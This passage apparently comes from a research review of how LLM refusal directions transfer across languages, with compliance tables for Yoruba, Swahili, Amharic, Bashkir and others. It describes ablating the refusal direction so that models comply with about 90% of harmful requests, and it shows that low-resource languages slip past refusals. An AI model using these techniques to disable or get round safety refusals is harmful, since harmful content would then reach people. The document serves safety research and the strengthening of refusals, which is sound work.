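$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Removing the English direction made the models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. Refusals in Thai therefore seem to depend on nearly the same internal direction as refusals in English.

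Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2% in English. Adding the English direction to Google's Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. The title's claim of universality therefore applies to languages in which the model already refuses.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures in other languages to the vectors of harmful and harmless requests, which form less distinct clusters outside English. On a score where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters, Llama reached 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But it scored 0.32 in Yoruba, where it was far less safe than in German, so the score does not reliably predict where a model will fail.

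### Under a tenth of the English signal

In August 2026, Oppong and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language, $r_\ell$, and measured how much of it lies along the English direction, $r_{\text{en}}$:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

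At 100%, harmful requests differ from harmless ones along the English direction by as much as they do in English. At 0% they don't differ along it at all, and a negative value means that they differ in the opposite direction. These are the results for literal translations at layer 16:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −1.1% | −7.4% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
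| Amharic | −7.4% | −1.2% | 2.1% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | 1.0% | −0.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the numerator is 4.73 and the denominator 17.32:

$$\frac{4.73}{17.32} = 27.3\%$$

The retained component is the cosine similarity of the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so it can be low because $r_\ell$ is short or because it differs in direction from the English vector. For Swahili in Llama the cosine is 0.46, so the Swahili vector is $0.273 / 0.46 = 0.59$ times as long as the English one. If the two pointed in the same direction, the retained component would be 59%. In the other eleven cases the cosine is at most 0.14, so the low values there come mainly from the difference in direction.

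### How both findings could be true

Resource level probably explains part of the disagreement. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments of Wang and colleagues in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table gives compliance with harmful requests:

| Language | No intervention | English direction removed | English direction added |
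|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

Belarusian, which is close to Russian, behaved much like a high-resource language. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction restored only some refusals. Transfer from these languages to English was weaker still. Removing the Bashkir direction in English raised compliance only from 5% to 6%, while removing the Belarusian direction raised it to 93%.

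Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. A direction seems to transfer better the more reliably the model refuses in the language it comes from.

The two groups also measured different things. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse before computing a direction, while Oppong and colleagues kept all harmful requests. The first method therefore captures the model's internal state when it is likely to refuse, while the second averages over all harmful requests, including those the model would answer. A model that rarely refuses in Amharic could use the same direction in both languages when it does refuse, yet show almost no signal on average across harmful Amharic requests.

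Two features of the method may also have lowered the retained component. First, the harmless requests came from a different dataset in almost every language. For example, the Twi requests came from a collection of translated sentences and the Swahili requests from the Aya Dataset. The vectors therefore reflect differences in subject and style as well as harm. Second, all the main figures come from one layer. For Bashkir, Ivanova found almost no similarity to English at layer 30, the layer used for the English direction, but a clear peak around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, similarity peaked earlier, around layers 20 to 25.

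Localised wording is a weaker explanation, since literal translations scored just as low. For Swahili in Llama, localised requests retained 27.7% of the signal and literal ones 27.3%.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either, because both groups used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for their main comparisons. A larger or more multilingual model might still give a better result. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, which its developers trained specifically for English and the major Indian languages. The difference between harmful and harmless requests in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the same difference in each of five Indian languages, including Bengali and Tamil. They compared each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, so differences in subject are unlikely to explain the result. The choice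 of training data may matter more than the model's size.

Finally, a weak signal inside a model doesn't show how often the model refuses. Oppong and colleagues estimated this by calculating the probability that a response would open with one of a few standard refusal phrases. The probability averaged about 1%, but this measure misses refusals that are worded differently, such as Llama's reply about the bank account. It was highest in Hausa (3.6%), which retained almost none of the English signal, and only 0.2% in Swahili.

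### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured both representations and responses in the same versions of Llama and Qwen2.5 and in Gemma 2 9B. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Qwen2.5 refused 23% in Swahili, even though its retained component was slightly negative.

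They then computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its vector lay along that direction. They measured separation with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance.

This is hard to reconcile with the negative values for Amharic, which imply that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. Both results could hardly hold for the same requests at the same layer, so the choice of harmless requests or of layer probably explains some of the missing signal. However, the AUC may be too high, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different English collections and the direction could partly detect differences in topic or style that survive translation. A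 developer should use harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, as Kompella and Mahajan did. With 100 of each, an AUC of 0.85 is accurate to within about 0.05.

A model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones in a low-resource language without refusing the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages. They still ranked above harmless requests, but fewer reached the range in which the model usually refuses.

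The remedy they tested does not change the model's parameters. A small classifier uses the model's internal vectors to classify each request as harmful or harmless, with a threshold set using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the request is classified as harmful, the system adds the high-resource direction while the model generates its response. Otherwise, the system removes that direction.

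Across the three models and six languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. In Swahili, Llama refused 54% of harmful requests, up from 39%, and 1.4% of harmless ones, up from 0.8%. At about $6 each, the 64 examples would cost roughly $400.

The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, which points to the third question in the sequence. In Qwen2.5, the classifier had labelled 68% correctly, but the model still didn't refuse after the system added the direction. That points to the fourth question, or back to the second, because the judge recorded only whether the model refused, and some of these responses may have been incoherent rather than harmful.

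Sarvam-30B can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. Kompella and Mahajan found that the direction for harm in the middle layers was almost unrelated to the change in later layers that produced a refusal. When they added the harm direction once, it faded within about two layers. When they added it at every token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones.

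Sarvam sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all by the last layer. A refusal learned in English could therefore fail in Bengali even after the model has recognised the harm. This evidence comes from one model and a fairly small set of requests.

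As a simpler test, a developer without access to the internal vectors can send the Swahili request with its English translation and ask for an answer in Swahili. If the model now refuses in good Swahili, it can write a refusal, so the fault lies in how it understands the Swahili request or acts on it. The first test in the sequence then shows which of the two is at fault.

### Is pretraining the limit?

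The idea that refusal training can't make up for missing pretraining text goes back to Shen and colleagues. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on safety data translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The table gives the share of relevant responses that were harmful:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
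| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning from preferences | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The base model was almost equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap appeared during safety training. The languages had equal amounts of safety training data, so a shortage of examples can't explain the gap. In low-resource languages, the reward model used for reinforcement learning picked the better of two responses only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Shen and colleagues concluded that the model had seen too little of these languages in pretraining to learn from the safety data.

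Their direct test of this explanation was less convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining, and the share of harmful responses in low-resource languages fell from 70.6% to 68.2%. It fell by the same 2.4 points in high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow.

Later results show that post-training can do much more when the model is already competent in the language. Self-distillation made Llama 3 8B much safer in Swahili, and refusal training on MSafeTemp also helped in languages outside its training set. Aziz and colleagues improved refusals without changing any parameters.

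Llama 2 started out much weaker. Even Meta's chat version had a following rate of only 37% in the low-resource languages, compared with 91% in the high-resource ones. It mostly failed at the first or second step, where refusal training has little to build on. Qwen3-8B had a similar problem in Swahili, which it could hardly write. Pretraining seems to limit how well a model can understand and write a language. Once it can do both, missing refusals are often a post-training problem.

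Tuning can also cause the lag, as when Shin and Hwang tuned Llama on ordinary instructions. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan with a similar result. A developer should therefore run the same tests on the model from before the Swahili tuning. If that version understood and wrote Swahili about as well but refused more harmful requests, the tuning removed some of its refusals. In that case, adding refusals of harmful requests, along with harmless requests that resemble them, to the tuning mix is a better first step than collecting more Swahili text.
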